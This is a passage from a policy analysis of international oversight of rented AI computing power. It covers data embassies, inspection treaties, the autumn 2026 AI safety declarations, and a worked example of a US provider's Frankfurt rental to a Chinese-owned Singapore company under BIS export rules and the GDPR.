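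Some host governments are already extending their supervision of data centres for other reasons. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under the country's cyber security rules and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A regulator that receives such reports acquires inspectors, reporting systems and a list of sites, though it doesn't learn who rents the chips.

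BIS would be the main objector, because it doesn't trust every host to report honestly. Privacy groups might object too, since the host would be building a register of every large computing customer in the country. And the arrangement can't make the two governments want the same thing, as a host can report accurately on a Chinese-owned customer and still want to keep the business.

### Data embassies

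A *data embassy* is a set of servers located in one country but under the legal control of another. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, under an agreement the two governments signed in 2017. It holds copies of important state records, such as the land and population registers, in case an attack or invasion destroys the originals. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission.

Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed a much broader arrangement in April 2025, when it published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of hub. In the first, a foreign government could run a data centre for its own use. In the second, a company could run one under a foreign country's law. In the third, customers of an ordinary Saudi data centre could have their data governed by the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia had approved, and Saudi courts would help enforce that state's orders.

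If an American provider ran a hub in Riyadh under American law, the same country's law would govern both the company and its customers' data, and no Saudi secrecy rule would block a BIS subpoena. But if Saudi Arabia approved China under the same draft, a Chinese company's data in Riyadh would fall under Chinese law, including the ban on giving data to foreign law enforcement without permission. BIS would still control the supply of chips, but the records would be even harder to get.

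Germany couldn't offer the American version, because the GDPR is EU law and Germany can't suspend it in part of Frankfurt by signing a treaty with the United States.

Citizens of the host country may also object. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against Pax Silica and a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The American-led plans there include AI data centres. A government that proposed an American data embassy could expect at least as much opposition.

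### Joint and international inspection

Two governments can inspect each other's sites. Brazil and Argentina have done this with nuclear material since 1991 through a joint agency, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. Both countries accept the same scrutiny, so neither can complain of being singled out. The United States would find this hard to accept for AI, because German or Malaysian inspectors would then be entitled to visit clusters in Virginia.

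An international body could send inspectors instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can protect secrets during a visit. Under its rules on *managed access*, a host facing an inspection at another country's request may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. Logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of visiting an AI cluster, so a treaty on compute would need a different arrangement, such as re-running sampled work in front of the inspectors.

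Even under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, and American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. The United States is therefore unlikely to open its most valuable computing sites to inspection without a similar exception.

Researchers have proposed more demanding schemes for AI. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would require monitoring of every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. The Berlin start-up's 4,000 chips are 250 times that threshold. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that can be verified and independently audited. The technical evidence only partly supports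 this claim, because it is feasible now to count chips but not to prove what a large cluster has computed.

A treaty would settle the sovereignty objection, because the host would have consented to the visits. The GDPR would still matter, since its rules on transfers cover international organisations as well as foreign countries. Military users would object, and so would any AI company that feared the inspectors might leak information to its competitors.

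### What governments have backed since September

Political support for international oversight of AI grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. Very little of it concerns access to data centres.

The Paris Call of 9 November is the most detailed of the recent texts. Nine national leaders and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed it that day, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Neither the American nor the German government was among them. The signatories promised common methods for evaluating advanced models, faster sharing of information about serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promised ways to shut down models under their control, even during training, and support for outside evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

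The Call gives no one a right to enter a data centre or see a provider's customer records. The whistleblower channels could help a little, particularly where a developer owns its own data centre and no independent provider can contradict it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power. President Macron has since suggested giving it some by making agreement to its principles a condition of access to markets.

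In a video message to a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted it ready within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026), but he leaves office at the end of December and his successor will have to pursue it. The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026), but neither request amounts to a proposal for inspecting data centres.

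Participants in Barbados proposed that developing countries share regional pools of AI chips. If several governments paid for one cluster, they would have to decide at the outset which of them could see its records, so joint oversight might be easier to try there than at a private site in Frankfurt.

Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The plan has four "guardrails". Humans must be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Customer checks on rented chips would fit under the last guardrail, but the government doesn't mention them in its announcement. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

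A statement from September comes closer to inspection than any of these. It asks UN members to consider a new international body that could write standards, help with verification and call governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders of Germany and Singapore signed it, as did the UAE's foreign minister. No one from the United States or China was among the original signatories, and of the November rule's five countries, only Singapore signed.

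These initiatives focus mostly on models and their developers. This is a sensible start, because outside experts can test a model over a network without visiting the data centre where it runs. But this approach works only for developers who disclose their models. Someone who rents 4,000 chips through a shell company to train a model secretly won't submit it for evaluation, and the provider's records may be the only sign that it exists.

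### A rental in Frankfurt without an agreement

Suppose an American provider wants to rent 4,000 H100s in Frankfurt to a Singapore company for six months. The company's ultimate parent is in Hangzhou, China. The provider's German subsidiary runs the site and will sign the contract. The chips are already there, and until now European customers have used them.

The rental needs a BIS licence. The customer is headquartered in Singapore, but its ultimate parent is in China, and the chips total 63.3 million TPP, more than five times the threshold. Serving this customer is a new use, so the licence is needed even though the chips are already in Germany. The separate licence for chips sent to Singapore doesn't apply, since these chips aren't going there.

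The provider's headquarters in Virginia applies to BIS, which asks for the whole customer file. The provider should tell BIS only who controls the customer, how much computing power the customer will get, and what it is for. The table sorts the file, and its last column covers a possible future arrangement in which a German authority collects the records.

| Record | Does BIS need it? | Personal data? | Without an agreement | With German collection |
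|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and headquarters | Yes | Usually not | Provider sends it | German authority sends it |
| Ultimate parent's name and headquarters | Yes, this decides whether the rental needs a licence | Usually not | Provider sends it | German authority checks and sends it |
| Number of chips and rental period | Yes | No | Provider sends them | German authority sends them |
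| Intended use | Yes | Usually not | Provider sends the customer's statement | German authority sends it, after checking if necessary |
| Names of directors and individual owners | Only to check them against blacklists | Yes | Provider checks and sends the result | German authority checks, and names only matches |
| Login records | Only if someone else may be using the chips | Yes | Stay in Frankfurt | German authority reads them in Germany |
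| Passport copies | No | Yes | Stay in Frankfurt | Stay in Frankfurt |
| Code, training data, weights and prompts | No | Often | Stay in Frankfurt | Stay in Frankfurt |

The login records would add almost nothing to this application. They might show engineers signing in from Hangzhou, but BIS already knows that the parent company is there. They would matter later if BIS granted the licence for the Singapore staff only. The provider could then report how many logins came from each country without identifying who made them.

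Most of the useful facts can reach Washington fairly easily. The German subsidiary sends its parent in Virginia the number of chips and the rental period, and the parent includes them in the licence application. Neither is personal data, and the Data Act's limits probably don't apply between businesses.

The names need more care because the GDPR protects the Singapore company's directors. It covers them even though they live in Singapore, because a German company is handling their data. The provider can record why it needs to check their names, check them in Frankfurt against the public American blacklists, and tell BIS that it found no match. If BIS insists on a name, the customer can often send it directly from Singapore to Virginia, so the provider doesn't have to send it from Germany. Singapore's law largely exempts business contact details, and the GDPR doesn't normally apply when a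 Singapore company reports its own directors.

Asking the Hangzhou parent company for its shareholder list could cause trouble under China's Order 835. The provider should start with Singapore's company register and whatever the parent has already published, and ask the parent only to confirm where its headquarters are.

Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance also forbids German businesses to declare that they are taking part in a boycott of another country, with exceptions for sanctions that the UN, the EU or Germany has also adopted. The maximum fine is €500,000. A promise to BIS that the Frankfurt site "will not serve Chinese-owned companies" could come close to such a declaration. The German subsidiary is safer reporting facts about one customer and leaving the decision to BIS.

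What happens if the customer objects depends on who is objecting, and to what:

- The Singapore company may object that the number of chips is a trade secret. If the contract lets the provider disclose it to export control authorities, the objection fails. If the contract doesn't, the provider can refuse to sign until the customer agrees.
- A director may object under Article 21 of the GDPR, which lets people oppose a use of their data that rests on legitimate interests. The provider then has to stop, unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh hers or needs the data for legal claims. It can usually just leave her name out.
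- The Hangzhou parent may refuse to confirm anything. If public records leave its identity in doubt, the provider can't complete the application and shouldn't start the rental.

An objection is more serious for the provider if the rental was already running when the November rule appeared, because the provider has only until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If it has no licence after that date, it must either stop the service, and perhaps be sued by the customer, or risk its future chip supplies.

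BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a monthly report of chip-hours. If BIS refuses, the provider could still offer up to 758 H100s without this licence, provided it has no other such customers whose chips BIS would add to the total.

Verification is the weak point. At $2 per chip-hour, the six-month rental would bring in about $35 million, so the provider has a strong incentive not to scrutinize an answer that suits it. BIS can't inspect the Frankfurt site without German permission. Attestation by the chips wouldn't help, because it doesn't show who is renting them.

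### The same rental with German collection

Now suppose Germany has passed a law requiring providers to report large customers to its export control office, BAFA, and signed a binding agreement with the United States on sharing the results. (Neither exists today.) The law uses the same threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, so the provider doesn't have to count chips in two ways.

Before the rental starts, the German subsidiary sends BAFA the customer's details, including the names of its directors and main owners. German law now requires this report, so the subsidiary no longer has to weigh its own interests against those of the people named. BAFA checks the ownership chain and screens the names. If something looks wrong, its inspectors can visit the site, count the machines and read the login records in Germany.

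BAFA then sends BIS the first four items in the table and its conclusion about the names. BAFA identifies a person only if she matches a blacklist or if BIS gives a specific reason for asking. BIS still decides on the licence, but BAFA, which has no stake in the rental, has checked the facts.

A director can't use Article 21 against a report that the law requires. She or the company would have to ask a German court to stop BAFA from sending the data. A lawsuit over a new rental mostly hurts the customer, because the chips stay unavailable until BIS decides. If the rental already exists, the customer benefits from delay, so the agreement needs deadlines and a rule on whether the service may continue in the meantime.

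The agreement also needs a clause making BAFA the only channel for these records. Otherwise, if BAFA withheld a name, BIS could order the provider's headquarters in Virginia to produce it. The US Treasury had no such alternative when it accepted Europol's checks. Washington would be giving one up here, and would probably do so only if it valued BAFA's inspections more than the few passport copies BAFA might withhold.

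Germany would want something in return too, perhaps the same information about customers in Virginia who worry European governments, and assurances about future chip supplies. It would also have to defend the arrangement at home when the two governments disagreed about a customer. BAFA might find that the Singapore company had told the truth, and BIS could still refuse the licence because of the parent in Hangzhou. A German agency would then have supplied the evidence for stopping a rental that German law allows.
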